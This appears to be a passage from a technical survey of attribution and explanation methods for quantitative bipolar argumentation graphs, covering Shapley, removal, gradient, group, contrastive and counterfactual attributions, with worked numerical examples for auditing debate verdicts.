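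Shapley attribution for arguments satisfies efficiency, so it is complete, and it has the corresponding linear property. A single attribution can be as ambiguous as in the theorem. At e = 0.6, the scanner argument has a Shapley attribution of −0.09 under DF-QuAD, but raising its base score would strengthen the claim. A lone attacker of strength 0.18 also lowers a claim with a base score of 0.5 by 0.09, and raising the attacker's base score would weaken the claim. An auditor given only −0.09 could not tell these cases apart.

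But besides that number, an auditor of an argument graph normally knows the arrows, the base scores and the scoring rule. Together these determine the function exactly, so the auditor can evaluate it at any input. The theorem concerns someone who has to infer a model's behaviour from attributions alone, when the model could be any member of a large class. It therefore limits what readers can infer from a published table of Shapley attributions, but not what an auditor can learn by rerunning the scoring. If a neural network scored the debate instead of a formula, the auditor would be much closer to the situation the theorem describes.

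Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend rerunning the model. They prove that enough evaluations can reveal whether a model is sensitive to a feature, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations detect a sensitive model more than 90 per cent of the time and never misclassify an insensitive model as sensitive.

Far fewer forward passes are usually enough to show how the verdict depends on one argument's base score. Scoring the scanner graph at e = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 takes 101 passes. Every value of e is within 0.005 of a tested one, and the claim's strength never changes at a rate above 0.5, so the nearest tested value gives the verdict to within 0.0025. The results would show both the fall and the recovery in the claim's strength, which no single attribution can represent.

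### Choosing a method

Naudot and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding a small change that moves the verdict, measuring the effect of an argument's presence, and distributing the whole change among the arguments. These correspond to the gradient, removal and Shapley attribution. With two further questions, the guide is:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| What would the verdict be if we struck this claim from the record? | Removal |
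| How much did this claim do on its own, before others attacked or supported it? | Intrinsic removal |
| How can we divide the whole change among the arguments? | Shapley |
| Which base score would move the verdict most if it were slightly wrong? | Gradient |
| What would the verdict be if this base score were 0, or 0.9? | Rescoring with the new base score |

An attribution of 0 is worth checking, whichever method produced it. If removal gives 0 and Shapley attribution does not, the argument was probably redundant or had effects that cancelled out. If removal and the gradient have opposite signs, the auditor should report both. For the scanner, the auditor could usefully report that the claim would score 0.12 higher without the scanner argument, but that a slightly more reliable scanner would raise the claim's score.

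### Conjectures and open cases

Proximity means that a more distant argument never matters more than the one it acts through. One of the two conjectures Kampik and colleagues left is that Shapley attribution satisfies proximity when every path from the more distant argument to the topic consists only of supports.

This has a short proof. Let x be the more distant argument and y the nearer one, and take any set S of other arguments. Adding x to S does nothing to the topic, because x needs y to reach it. Adding y to S can only raise the topic or leave it unchanged, because y also reaches the topic only through supports. Subtracting the two Shapley formulas gives

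φ(y) − φ(x) = Σ w(S) · [σ_{S ∪ {y}}(a) − σ_{S ∪ {x}}(a)], summed over all such sets S,

where every weight w(S) is positive. No term is negative, so φ(y) is at least as large as φ(x). Since x can never lower the topic, φ(x) is not negative either, and proximity follows.

The other conjecture is that the gradient satisfies strong faithfulness in graphs where, for any two arguments, raising the base score of one either never lowers the strength of the other or never raises it. The conjecture holds when the gradient is not 0. If the verdict never falls as a base score rises, and is rising at the current score, then every higher score gives a higher verdict than the current one.

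When the gradient is 0, the conjecture fails under at least four of the five semantics. Suppose a topic has a base score of 0, an attacker of strength 0.5 and a supporter of strength 0.2. The topic's strength stays at 0, and the supporter's gradient is 0 because a slightly stronger supporter would still be weaker than the attacker. But a supporter of strength 0.9 would raise the topic's strength to 0.4 under DF-QuAD, and to a positive value under QE and SD-DF-QuAD. Under EBT, a weak supporter beside a stronger one has a gradient of 0 until it becomes the stronger of the two. The example with a base score of 0 does not work under EB, where such a topic always stays at 0.

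Kampik and colleagues also leave open whether the gradient satisfies proximity under EBT, and which of the principles survive in graphs with cycles.

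## Attributing to relations and to groups of arguments

An argument can raise the verdict along one path and lower it along another, but a single attribution shows only the net effect. For example, "the inspector was not qualified" (0.5) attacks both the safety claim (0.5) and the crack report (0.9), which itself attacks the claim. Its Shapley attribution under DF-QuAD is −0.081, which doesn't show that it also helps the claim by weakening the report.

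Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Explaining Arguments' Strength*, begin with a similar case. A film review raises a film's score by supporting a famous actor and an influential director, but lowers it by attacking the film's genre, which also counts in the film's favour. Because the attribution to the review as a whole is positive, the harm isn't visible. They therefore attribute the change in the score to relations, the individual attacks and supports.

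### Attacks and supports as players

In their method, every argument stays in the graph with its base score, and the arrows are the players in the Shapley calculation. The value of a set of arrows is the topic's strength when the graph contains only those arrows, minus the topic's base score. As before, the attributions add up to the topic's total change.

The inspector dispute has three arrows:

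| Relation | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Inspector argument attacks the safety claim | −0.175 |
| Inspector argument attacks the crack report | +0.075 |
| Crack report attacks the safety claim | −0.2625 |

The sum is −0.3625, which is the change in the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.1375. The attack on the report has no effect until the report attacks the claim. It then raises the claim's strength by 0.225 if the inspector argument does not yet attack the claim, and by 0.1125 if it does. Weighting these two increases by 1/6 and 1/3 and adding them gives the attack an attribution of 0.075.

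The relation attributions show where an argument helps and where it hurts, but they don't give its net effect. The inspector argument's two arrows add up to −0.1 instead of −0.081, because each arrow can now enter the graph without the other. Deleting the argument would lower the claim by 0.0875, so both totals would mislead an auditor who was considering deleting it. Yin and colleagues leave the formal relationship between the two kinds of attribution to future work.

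If every argument has only one outgoing arrow, deleting the arrow has the same effect on the topic as deleting the argument, so the arrow and the argument get equal Shapley attributions. In the bridge example, the report's attack gets −0.3125 and the log's support gets −0.0625, the same values as the report and the log themselves. Relation attributions add information only when at least one argument has several outgoing arrows.

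The main worked example in *Explaining Arguments' Strength* has such an argument. Two arguments support the topic, a third attacks both supporters, and a fourth attacks the third. All five base scores are 0.5, and DF-QuAD raises the topic's strength to 0.8047.

| Relation | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Each support for the topic | +0.16875 |
| Each attack on a supporter | −0.0318 |
| Attack on the supporters' attacker | +0.0307 |

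The five attributions add up to 0.3047, the topic's total rise. The paper later gives 0.1608 for each of the two supports, but the correct value is 0.16875, because 0.1608 would make the total only 0.289. Deleting one support lowers the topic by 0.117, which is less than that support's attribution because the other support remains.

### When the arrows determine the sign

If an arrow points at the topic, or if only one path leads from its target to the topic, the sign of its attribution depends on the number of attacks among the arrow itself and the arrows after it. As with gradients, the attribution is never positive if this number is odd and never negative if it is even. Deleting the arrow never changes the topic's strength in a way that contradicts this sign. The rule applies to both arrows from the inspector argument, although the argument itself has two paths to the claim.

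The guarantee fails when several paths lead from the arrow's target to the topic. In the earlier scanner example, "the new scanner is reliable" (0.6) supports three findings, one for the safety claim and two against it. Suppose "the scanner passed its calibration" (0.75) supports the scanner argument and raises its strength to 0.9. Deleting this support would lower the safety claim's strength from 0.455 to 0.38 under DF-QuAD, yet the support's attribution is −0.005. The attribution is negative because, in many of the orders, some of the later arrows are still missing when the support is added, and strengthening the scanner argument then weakens the safety claim.

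### Fraud detection and language learning

Yin and colleagues applied relation attribution to the e-commerce fraud graph. The topic's strength under DF-QuAD is 0.254, below the threshold of 0.5, so the case does not count as fraud. The graph's 47 relations form about 140 trillion possible sets, too many for an exact calculation, so Yin and colleagues estimated each attribution from 1,000 randomly drawn sets.

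They found 29 relations with positive attributions and 18 with negative ones. The largest positive attribution (0.255) belongs to a support and the largest negative one (−0.456) to an attack, both pointing directly at the topic. Together they account for −0.201 of the total change of −0.246. The attribution smallest in magnitude, 0.0000283, belongs to a relation far from the topic.

This case doesn't show any advantage of attributing to relations over attributing to arguments. The graph is a tree in which every argument has one outgoing arrow, so the exact Shapley attributions would be the same for arguments as for relations. The sampling is also less efficient than it could be, because each observation takes two forward passes, for a total of 94,000. Sampling 1,000 random orders instead would take about 47,000 passes, give the same number of observations per relation, and guarantee that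 the estimates add up to the total change.

For the second case study, they asked GPT-3.5 to argue about the claim "It is easy for children to learn a foreign language well", and to state its confidence in each argument. They prescribed the structure so that the graph would not be a tree:

- The argument that children lack cognitive maturity (0.6) attacks the claim.
- The argument that young brains are more adaptable (0.9) supports the claim.
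- The argument that early immersion works better (0.7) supports the claim. The maturity argument attacks it and the adaptability argument supports it.

QE raises the claim's strength from 0.8 to 0.90. The maturity argument's direct attack on the claim gets an attribution of −0.1078. The maturity argument also has a path to the claim through the immersion argument, and Yin and colleagues add up the attributions along that path to get +0.0884. They conclude that the path contributes positively to the claim.

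That sum is easy to misread because it is positive even though both arrows from the maturity argument hurt the claim. By the QE formula, it consists of about −0.006 for the maturity argument's attack on immersion and +0.094 for immersion's support of the claim, which would exist even if nobody had mentioned maturity. An auditor who wants to know what an argument did along each path should look only at the arrows that leave it, not those further along.

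### Adjusting weights to reach a desired score

A relation can also have a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how relevant one argument is to another. The semantics multiplies an attacker's or supporter's strength by this weight before combining it with the others. A weight of 1 leaves the calculation unchanged, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the relation. *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) defines a relation's gradient attribution as the rate at which the topic's strength changes with the relation's weight.

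If w₁ is the weight of the crack report's attack on the safety claim and w₂ is the weight of the log's support for the report, the DF-QuAD verdict on the bridge is

σ(a) = 0.5 · [1 − w₁ · (0.5 + 0.25 · w₂)].

With both weights at 1, the gradient is −0.375 for w₁ and −0.125 for w₂. These values equal the removal attributions of the report and the log, whereas the gradients for their base scores were both −0.25. The verdict is linear in each weight here, so the gradient gives the exact effect of reducing a weight to 0. Setting a relation's weight to 0 is equivalent to deleting the relation, unlike setting an argument's base score to 0, which differs from deleting the argument.

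Yin and colleagues use these gradients to help people contest a score. In a film recommender, for example, the base scores come from reviews, while the weights represent how much a user cares about acting or writing. If the user thinks a film's score is wrong, the system can look for weights that produce the desired score. Changing weights also allows finer corrections than changing base scores. In their example, an argument about Ben Affleck supports either the film's acting or its writing and attacks the other. A user who disagrees only about the acting can change just the weight of the argument's relation to acting.

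The highest attainable score comes from giving all supports a weight of 1 and all attacks a weight of 0. The lowest comes from giving a weight of 1 to attacks on the topic and supports for other arguments, and a weight of 0 to supports for the topic and attacks on other arguments. Yin and colleagues prove that every score between these limits is attainable. For the bridge, the range is 0.125 to 0.5, so the original verdict was already the lowest possible.

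Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the gradient for every weight, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient while keeping it between 0 and 1, and rescores the topic. It stops when the score is within 0.01 of the target. If it hasn't reached that range after 1,000 rounds, it starts again from different weights. Suppose someone wants the bridge verdict to be 0.3. With very small steps, the algorithm reaches this score with weights of about 0.56 for the attack and 0.88 for the support. But an attack weight of 0.8 and a support weight of 0 would also give 0.3, and the target score does not determine which pair of weights better represents the person's view.

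They tested the algorithm on two kinds of randomly generated graphs, with 100 graphs for each configuration. The target was always the midpoint of the attainable range.

| | Sparse graphs | Layered graphs resembling neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 to 100 arguments, with about as many relations | Up to 65 arguments and 904 relations |
| Semantics | DF-QuAD, QE and a restricted Euler-based rule | A rule that reproduces a neural network's calculation |
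| Targets reached | 100% | 100% |
| Attempts | Averages of 1 to 1.014, never more than 4 | 1, except for one graph that needed 2 |
| Average run time | Under 1.5 seconds | Up to 12.5 seconds |
| Median run time | Under 0.12 seconds | Up to 6.44 seconds |

The success rate for sparse graphs is less impressive than it looks because, given how Yin and colleagues generated these graphs, about 13 per cent of them have no arrow pointing at the topic. In those graphs, the topic can only score its base score, which is also the target, so the algorithm has nothing to do. The result for the layered graphs is stronger. The run times could probably be shorter, since the algorithm estimates gradients by changing one weight at a time, while a single backward pass would compute all of them exactly.

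Yin and colleagues tested whether the algorithm reaches a target, but did not ask people whether the new weights made sense to them. They warn that someone could use the method to steer outcomes covertly. In a debate, whoever controls the weights could obtain any verdict in the attainable range without adding, removing or refuting an argument. An auditor would therefore need a record of every change to the weights.

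### Attributing to a group

Some effects belong to several arguments together. Under DF-QuAD, the snapped cable and the collapsed pier each have a removal attribution of 0. But deleting both objections raises the safety claim from 0 back to 0.5, so the pair has an attribution of −0.5.

Naudot and colleagues extend four attribution methods to groups in this way:

- Removal deletes the whole group and rescores the topic.
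- Intrinsic removal first cuts the arrows that enter the group from outside, but keeps the arrows within it.
- Shapley attribution treats the group as one player and every other argument as a separate player.
- The maximum gradient is the highest gradient attribution of any member.

The maximum gradient has a narrower use than the others: finding which member's base score we should raise to increase the verdict fastest. Naudot and colleagues suggest taking the minimum instead when the goal is to lower the verdict.

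Two arguments that each lower the verdict can raise it together. Suppose "the inspector's instruments were faulty" (0.5) is added to the argument that the inspector was not qualified. Both attack the crack report (0.9) and the safety claim (0.5). Under DF-QuAD, the report falls to 0.225 and the claim to 0.097. Deleting either of the two arguments raises the claim to 0.1375, so each has a removal attribution of −0.041. Deleting both restores the report to 0.9 and lowers the claim to 0.05, so the pair has a removal attribution of +0.047.

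Either argument alone weakens the report almost as much as both do together. Adding the second therefore helps the claim only a little, and its direct attack on the claim outweighs that help. An auditor who removed both arguments because each had a negative attribution would lower the claim's strength. Naudot and colleagues found such reversals under all five semantics they examined, for both kinds of removal and for Shapley attribution.

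In their application to peer review, a review's recommendation starts at 0.5. Novelty and appropriateness support it, while impact and the comparison with earlier work attack it, and DF-QuAD gives it 0.495. Novelty and impact are the most subjective of the four, so an editor might want to know what would happen without them. Together they have a removal attribution of +0.045, so the recommendation would fall to 0.45. Their Shapley attribution as a group is similar, at 0.048. Their maximum gradient is 0.2, but this is novelty's gradient and does not reflect impact.

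### Which principles hold for groups

Contribution existence, directionality and counterfactuality carry over to groups with little change. Efficiency has two versions. The strong one requires the group attributions to add up to the topic's total change however we divide the arguments into groups, and the weak one requires this for at least one division. Naudot and colleagues also propose three new principles:

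- Consistency: if two groups both have positive attributions, or both have negative ones, their union does not have the opposite sign.
- Monotonicity: adding arguments to a group never lowers its attribution.
- Balance: if the topic's attackers and supporters match one for one in final strength, the group containing all of them gets 0. Naudot and colleagues call this symmetry, but it differs from Shapley's symmetry axiom.

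The table lists the semantics under which each method satisfies each principle.

| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley | Maximum gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution existence | all five | all five | all five | QE, EB |
| Efficiency, every division | none | none | none | none |
| Efficiency, some division | all five | all five | all five | none |
| Directionality | all five | all five | all five | all five |
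| Counterfactuality | all five | none | none | none |
| Consistency | none | none | none | all five |
| Monotonicity | none | none | none | all five |
| Balance | all five | none | none | QE |

For groups of arguments, removal satisfies contribution existence even under DF-QuAD, where it failed for single arguments. This is easy to achieve, because the group of all arguments that can reach the topic always accounts for the whole change, but an auditor learns little from attributing the verdict to that entire group. The same group satisfies the weak version of efficiency. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that the principle no longer distinguishes between methods when it is extended to groups.

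The maximum gradient satisfies consistency and monotonicity simply because it takes a maximum. A group with one mild supporter and ten damaging attackers gets the supporter's positive gradient. Removal violates consistency, but this is not a fault. Deleting the two arguments about the inspection separately has the opposite effect from deleting them together, and any method that reports the effect of deletion has to show this. The Shapley-based measure from Al Anaissy and colleagues can't show such a reversal, because it defines a group's impact as the sum of its members' impacts.

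### What happens when a debater repeats an argument

More surprisingly, Shapley attribution does not satisfy strong efficiency, even though Kampik and colleagues proved that its attributions for single arguments always add up to the total change. This failure matters when someone states the same argument twice.

With only the cable and pier objections, each gets a Shapley attribution of −0.25 under DF-QuAD. If a debater restates the cable objection as "the bridge has lost a main cable", also with strength 1, the claim still falls from 0.5 to 0. Whichever of the three objections comes first causes the whole fall, and each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets about −0.167. The pier objection's attribution shrinks even though nobody has said anything new about the pier.

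With k versions of the cable objection, each version and the pier get an attribution of −0.5/(k + 1). Ten versions reduce the pier's attribution to −0.045 and give the cable versions −0.455 in total. Repetition therefore lets a debater take credit away from other arguments. It can also help hide a decisive falsehood, because each version looks minor even though their total has grown. An auditor who checked only arguments with attributions larger than 0.1 in absolute value would check none of the ten versions.

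Treating the two versions as one player solves the problem here, since each of the two players then gets −0.25, as before. But we have to use the same grouping for every attribution. Under the default method of Naudot and colleagues, the pair of cable objections gets −0.25 in a game with two players, while the pier gets −1/6 in a game with three, so the total is −0.417 instead of −0.5. They therefore also define a version that fixes the groups first and uses them throughout. This is an ordinary Shapley calculation with groups as players, so its attributions do add up.

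A fixed division also requires less computation. Forty arguments in five groups need 32 scorings, compared with about 1.1 trillion when every argument is a separate player. An auditor who also needs an attribution for each statement can use Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of the Shapley value, which divides the change among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. It gives the pier −0.25 and each version of the cable objection −0.125.

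Grouping cannot undo the effect of repetition on the verdict. Under QE, the cable and pier objections lower the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.1, and each gets −0.2. Restating the cable objection lowers the strength further, to 0.05, and changes the pier's attribution to −0.15, whether we treat the two cable objections as one player or two. Because QE counts the same fact twice, the only full remedy is to merge the duplicates before scoring.

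### Who decides the grouping

The groups have to be chosen by what the arguments mean, because the calculation gives no basis for choosing them. All three objections have the same base score and a single arrow to the claim, so the semantics cannot distinguish a repetition from a separate objection. If someone wrongly grouped the pier objection with the original cable objection, perhaps as "structural failures", the restated cable objection would be a player on its own and get −0.25, half of the total, even though it only repeats the original.

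Similar meaning is not always a reason to group arguments either. Two inspectors who separately report the same crack provide more evidence than one inspector who reports it twice, and each of their reports deserves its own attribution. A filter that compares wording, such as the one in ARGORA, might not distinguish these cases, since doing so requires information about where each statement came from.

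A debater who wants to hide a weak argument would prefer to put it in a large group, while an opponent would prefer to single it out. An auditor can limit their influence on the grouping by fixing the groups before anyone sees the attributions. If the right grouping is unclear, the auditor can compute the attributions for each plausible one and report any conclusion that changes.

### Measuring a speaker's whole case

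Grouping by speaker avoids most of these disputes, because a transcript records who said what. In *Assessing the Impact of Agents in Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Himeur, Yun and colleagues (2021) label every argument with its author and ask which author had the most influence on the topic. They suggest this could help detect mischievous behaviour that affects a result, or help teach students how to argue.

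Their measure deletes a speaker's arguments one at a time rather than all together, records the size of each effect without its sign, and combines the sizes by taking their sum, average, median or maximum, or a kind of product. This can miss joint effects. Suppose one speaker makes both the cable and the pier objections, each with a strength of 0.99, since the method requires base scores below 1. Under DF-QuAD, each deletion changes the claim's strength by only 0.005. The speaker's impact, measured by the sum, is therefore 0.01, although deleting both objections would raise the claim's strength from almost 0 to 0.5.

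Himeur and colleagues give the example of a smart home in which three systems argue about whether to turn on the heater. All the figures below follow from their base scores and arrows.

- The temperature sensor proposes turning on the heater (0.5), and supports this by reporting an undesirable 18 degrees (0.6).
- The general knowledge system objects that low temperatures are acceptable at night (0.3), and supports this objection by adding that the residents are asleep (0.8). It also doubts the sensor's reading (0.1).
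- The preference system attacks the objection about the night by saying that the resident, John, is sensitive to cold (0.4). It supports the sensor's report with John's past settings (0.5).

DF-QuAD gives the heater proposal a strength of 0.59. We can measure each system's influence on that strength by deleting its arguments one at a time and combining the effects, by deleting all its arguments together, or by computing Shapley values with the three systems as players. The proposal always stays in the graph.

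| System | Sum of single deletions | Average of single deletions | Whole case deleted | Shapley, systems as players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | 0.38 | 0.19 | +0.38 | +0.338 |
| General knowledge | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.31 | −0.372 |
| Preferences | 0.25 | 0.125 | +0.25 | +0.123 |

Himeur and colleagues ask which system will be decisive, and the answer depends on the measure. The knowledge system ranks first by the sum, partly because this measure counts the support from the sleeping residents twice, once when we delete that argument and again when we delete the objection it supports. The sensor has the largest effect when we delete whole cases. The knowledge system ranks first again in the Shapley calculation, because its objection would have been much stronger without the preference system's reply. Only the last two columns show that the knowledge system argued against the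 heater and the others argued for it, and only the Shapley column adds up to the actual rise of 0.09.

Another weakness of the average is that an argument with no connection to the topic lowers its author's average, even though it has no effect on the topic. In one of Himeur and colleagues' examples, a speaker whose only argument has an impact of 0.089 ranks above one with an impact of 0.075. If the first speaker adds an irrelevant argument, their average falls to 0.0445 and the order reverses. A debater could add such arguments to look less influential. The median has the same problem, but the sum, product and maximum don't.

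The choice of semantics can also change the ranking. In another of their examples, with ten arguments and three speakers, one speaker has an impact of 0.95 by the sum under DF-QuAD, while the others have 0.12 and 0.05. Under the Euler-based semantics, the same speaker has an impact of 0.04, and a different speaker ranks first with 0.06.

For a debate between two AI systems, calculating Shapley values by speaker takes only four scorings: with neither case, with each case alone, and with both. The result shows how far each debater moved the verdict, but not which subclaims moved it. A debater's case may also contain an argument that helped the opponent, and the total would hide this just as the inspector argument's single attribution hid its second path. An auditor who finds that one side's case caused most of the change still has to compute attributions for the arguments within it.

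## From a score to a decision

A judge usually has to use the score to accept or reject a claim, or to choose the better of two answers. Attributions divide the change in the score among the arguments, but the decision depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls. The argument that changed the score most may therefore not be the one that determined the decision.

### Arguments that tip the verdict

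Suppose the bridge reopens only if the safety claim scores at least 0.2. Under DF-QuAD the claim scores 0.125, so the bridge stays closed. Deleting the crack report would raise the score to 0.5, and deleting the ultrasound log would raise it to 0.25. Either deletion alone would reopen the bridge, although the report's Shapley attribution of −0.3125 is five times the log's −0.0625.

An argument is pivotal if deleting it reverses the decision. Which arguments are pivotal depends on the threshold, while the attributions stay the same:

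| Threshold | Decision | Decision without the report | Decision without the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.2 | reject | accept | accept |
| 0.3 | reject | accept | reject |
| 0.6 | reject | reject | reject |

With a threshold of 0.3, only the report is pivotal. With a threshold of 0.6, neither argument is pivotal, because the claim's base score of 0.5 would be too low even without any objections.

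We can identify pivotal arguments by comparing their removal attribution with the margin, which is the distance between the claim's score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the claim falls short by 0.075, and deleting the log adds 0.125, which is enough to pass the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the claim falls short by 0.175, so deleting the log is not enough.

Shapley attribution can be misleading when a threshold turns a score into a decision. In the earlier dispute, where "the inspector was not qualified" attacks both the crack report (0.9) and the safety claim, the claim scores 0.1375, so a judge with a threshold of 0.1 accepts it. Deleting the argument about the inspector would lower the score to 0.05 and reverse the decision, while deleting the report would raise the score further. The acceptance therefore depends on the argument about the inspector, even though its Shapley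 attribution is negative (−0.081).

The snapped cable and the collapsed pier are redundant under DF-QuAD. Either objection alone reduces the claim to 0, so neither is pivotal. One remedy is to share out the decision instead of the score. We give a set of arguments the value 1 if it leads to rejection and 0 otherwise, then compute Shapley values as before. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed this calculation in 1954 to measure voting power. The cable and the pier each get half of the rejection. In the bridge example, the report and the log also get half each when the threshold is 0.2, because rejection requires both, but the report gets all of it when the threshold is 0.3.

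The threshold also has to suit the semantics. With the same arguments and base scores, a threshold of 0.2 closes the bridge under DF-QuAD but would open it under QE, which gives the safety claim a score of 0.368.

### Why one answer beat another

When a judge chooses between two answers, an argument matters only if it affects them differently. An objection that weakens both equally may have a large attribution for each and still not affect the choice. In their 2026 paper on contrastive explanations, Yin and colleagues therefore attribute the difference in strength between two claims, rather than the strength of one, to individual arguments.

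Their introductory example classifies an animal that has stripes and eats plants. Both features support "zebra". Eating plants supports "horse" and stripes attack it, while "tiger" has the opposite arrows. With all base scores at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives zebra 0.875 and the other two 0.5 each. The Shapley attributions are:

| Feature | Zebra | Horse | Tiger | Zebra over horse | Zebra over tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
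| Stripes | +0.1875 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.4375 | −0.0625 |
| Eats plants | +0.1875 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.0625 | +0.4375 |

The last two columns show why zebra beat each rival, which the attributions for zebra alone can't show because they are all equal. Stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse, and eating plants distinguishes it from a tiger. Each of these columns adds up to the gap of 0.375. The small negative numbers arise when a feature supports both claims but helps the rival more. Eating plants helps the horse slightly more because the zebra's score is already closer to 1.

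To get a contrastive attribution, we subtract an argument's attribution for one claim from its attribution for the other. Yin and colleagues justify subtraction by listing what a contrastive attribution should do:

- Swapping the two claims reverses its sign.
- If the argument has an attribution of 0 for the second claim, the contrastive attribution equals the attribution for the first.
- If the argument's attributions for both claims are equal, the contrastive attribution is 0.
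- If the argument's attribution is larger for the first claim, the contrastive attribution is positive.

Subtraction meets all four requirements, but so do other formulas, such as (x − y)(1 + xy) for attributions x and y between −1 and 1. Only subtraction also satisfies additivity, which requires the attribution for zebra over tiger to equal the attribution for zebra over horse plus the attribution for horse over tiger.

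The proof adds a dummy claim with no arrows to or from it, so every argument's attribution for it is 0. By additivity, the zebra–horse comparison is the sum of the zebra–dummy and dummy–horse comparisons. By the second requirement, the zebra–dummy comparison equals the attribution for zebra. The same requirement and the sign reversal make the dummy–horse comparison equal to minus the attribution for horse. The sum is therefore the attribution for zebra minus the attribution for horse.

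The contrastive versions keep the properties of the methods they come from. The removal version gives the change in the gap when we delete an argument. For zebra over horse, the stripes argument scores 0.125 − (−0.25) = 0.375, which is the whole gap, so deleting it would leave a tie. The gradient version shows how the gap responds to small errors in a base score. The Shapley version's scores add up to the change in the gap, with a correction if the two claims affect each other.

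The healthcare case study needs that correction. Its graph links symptoms to diagnoses and diagnoses to three competing treatments, which attack one another. All base scores are 0.5. The graph has cycles, but its QE scores settle at 0.3564 for antiviral therapy, 0.2368 for antibiotics and 0.1479 for a bronchodilator. Antiviral therapy scores 0.1196 higher than antibiotics. The contrastive attributions of all the other arguments, including the bronchodilator, add up to 0.1123, and the remaining 0.0074 (with rounding) comes from the unequal effects of antiviral therapy and antibiotics on each other.

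Asthma counts against each treatment, but its contrastive attribution is close to 0. A raised white blood cell count hardly affects the score of antiviral therapy, but it counts against choosing antiviral therapy over antibiotics more than any other symptom does, because it strongly supports antibiotics. An auditor who looked only at the winning treatment's attributions would probably overlook it. Yin and colleagues describe the graph as simplified and not clinically validated, so it illustrates the method without testing it.

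The bias study comes closer to a test because Yin and colleagues planted the bias themselves. They used COMPAS, a dataset that labels criminal defendants as having a low, medium or high risk of reoffending. In the records of Black defendants, they changed about 70 per cent of the "low" labels to "medium" and about 70 per cent of the "medium" labels to "high". They trained a small neural network on the altered data and converted it into an argument graph.

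Changing only the race of one Black defendant to white changed the network's rating from medium risk to low. Race had the smallest gradient attribution of the eight inputs for "medium", at −0.0175, but the largest for "medium" over "low", at 0.2764. The attribution for "medium" was probably small because the altered labels moved Black defendants both into and out of that category, so the two effects largely cancelled.

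Yin and colleagues then examined all 141 correctly classified test cases in which changing the race turned a medium rating into a low one. The average rank of race clearly improved, from 5.16 for "medium" alone to 2.62 for "medium" over "low", but other inputs often still ranked above race, even though changing race alone could flip the rating. Yin and colleagues selected these cases by changing the race and rerunning the network, which had already exposed the bias in each one. The attribution is more useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know which input to change.

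### Why two answers changed places

Each round of a debate adds arguments or changes base scores. If a round reverses which answer leads, an auditor will want to know which changes were responsible. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2024) defines three kinds of explanation for such a reversal. Each is a set of added, removed or altered arguments.

- A sufficient explanation is a set whose changes would have disturbed the original order even if nothing else had changed.
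- A counterfactual explanation is a sufficient set with a further property: undoing its changes, while keeping all the others, restores the original order.
- A necessary explanation is a smallest sufficient set that overlaps every sufficient set. Without at least one of its changes, the order would have stayed the same.

A tie also counts as a change of order. Kampik and colleagues focus mainly on minimal sets, which contain no smaller set that would also qualify.

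For example, suppose a debate compares "reopen the bridge" (0.6) with "keep it closed" (0.5), and reopening leads. The next round adds three arguments. The crack report (0.5) and "the bridge failed its load test" (0.4) both attack reopening. "The photographs show a different bridge" (0.9) attacks the crack report. Nothing affects the other answer, which stays at 0.5. DF-QuAD gives reopening the following scores:

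| Arguments added | Score for reopening | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | reopen |
| Crack report | 0.3 | keep closed |
| Load test | 0.36 | keep closed |
| Photographs | 0.6 | reopen |
| Crack report and photographs | 0.57 | reopen |
| Crack report and load test | 0.18 | keep closed |
| Load test and photographs | 0.36 | keep closed |
| All three | 0.342 | keep closed |

The crack report and the load test are each a sufficient explanation, because either alone could have reversed the order. Only the load test is also a counterfactual explanation, because without it reopening would score 0.57 and lead again. Removing the crack report would still leave reopening at only 0.36, because the photographs had already cancelled out the report's effect. The pair is the necessary explanation, since the order could not have changed without at least one of them.

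The Shapley attributions for reopening are −0.216 for the load test, −0.141 for the crack report and +0.099 for the photographs. The counterfactual explanation shows that removing the crack report would leave the result unchanged, and that the load test is the argument to check. An auditor who saw only the attributions might conclude that the crack report was a substantial part of the reason for the reversal.

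At least one explanation exists whenever the order has changed, because all the changes together are sufficient. Finding every minimal explanation can require scoring each combination of changes, so explaining one round of a debate is far easier than explaining a long debate all at once. Kampik and colleagues provide software with shortcuts for the search, but they have not evaluated the explanations in real applications.

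### How much would have to change

Pivotal arguments show what deletion would do, but people contesting a decision more often dispute how much weight an argument deserves. They may want to know which base scores would have changed the outcome. *CE-QArg* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) calls such a set of base scores a counterfactual explanation, using the term in a different sense from the one above.

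In their example, a bank approves a loan if the approval argument scores at least 0.5. A high salary (0.3) supports approval, but a risk of layoffs (0.7) attacks the salary argument. A poor credit score (0.6) attacks approval, and a record of late payments (0.4) supports that attack. With a base score of 0.5 for approval, DF-QuAD gives approval a final score of 0.165, so the bank refuses the loan.

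The poor credit score has the largest Shapley attribution in absolute terms, −0.34, compared with +0.0975 for the salary. This identifies the main obstacle but doesn't show what would remove it. Deleting the credit argument would raise approval to 0.545. But an applicant who successfully disputed the credit score would still not get the loan, because reducing the argument's base score to 0 would raise approval only to 0.345. The late payments would still give the argument a strength of 0.4.

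Yin and colleagues distinguish three goals for the new base scores: to give the topic exactly the desired strength, to reach that strength without overshooting by more than a small amount δ, or to cross it by any amount. A threshold decision requires only the third. Their algorithm, CE-QArg, aims for the second, whose solutions also cross the threshold.

The algorithm takes a graph, a semantics, a topic argument and a desired strength. To raise the topic, it proceeds as follows:

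1. It counts the attacks on every path from each argument to the topic. If every path has an even number, the argument's base score should go up. If every path has an odd number, it should go down. Arguments with no path stay as they are.
2. For an argument with both kinds of path, it changes the base score by a small amount, rescores the topic and uses whichever direction helps. It repeats this test in every round, because the answer can change, as it did for the scanner argument.
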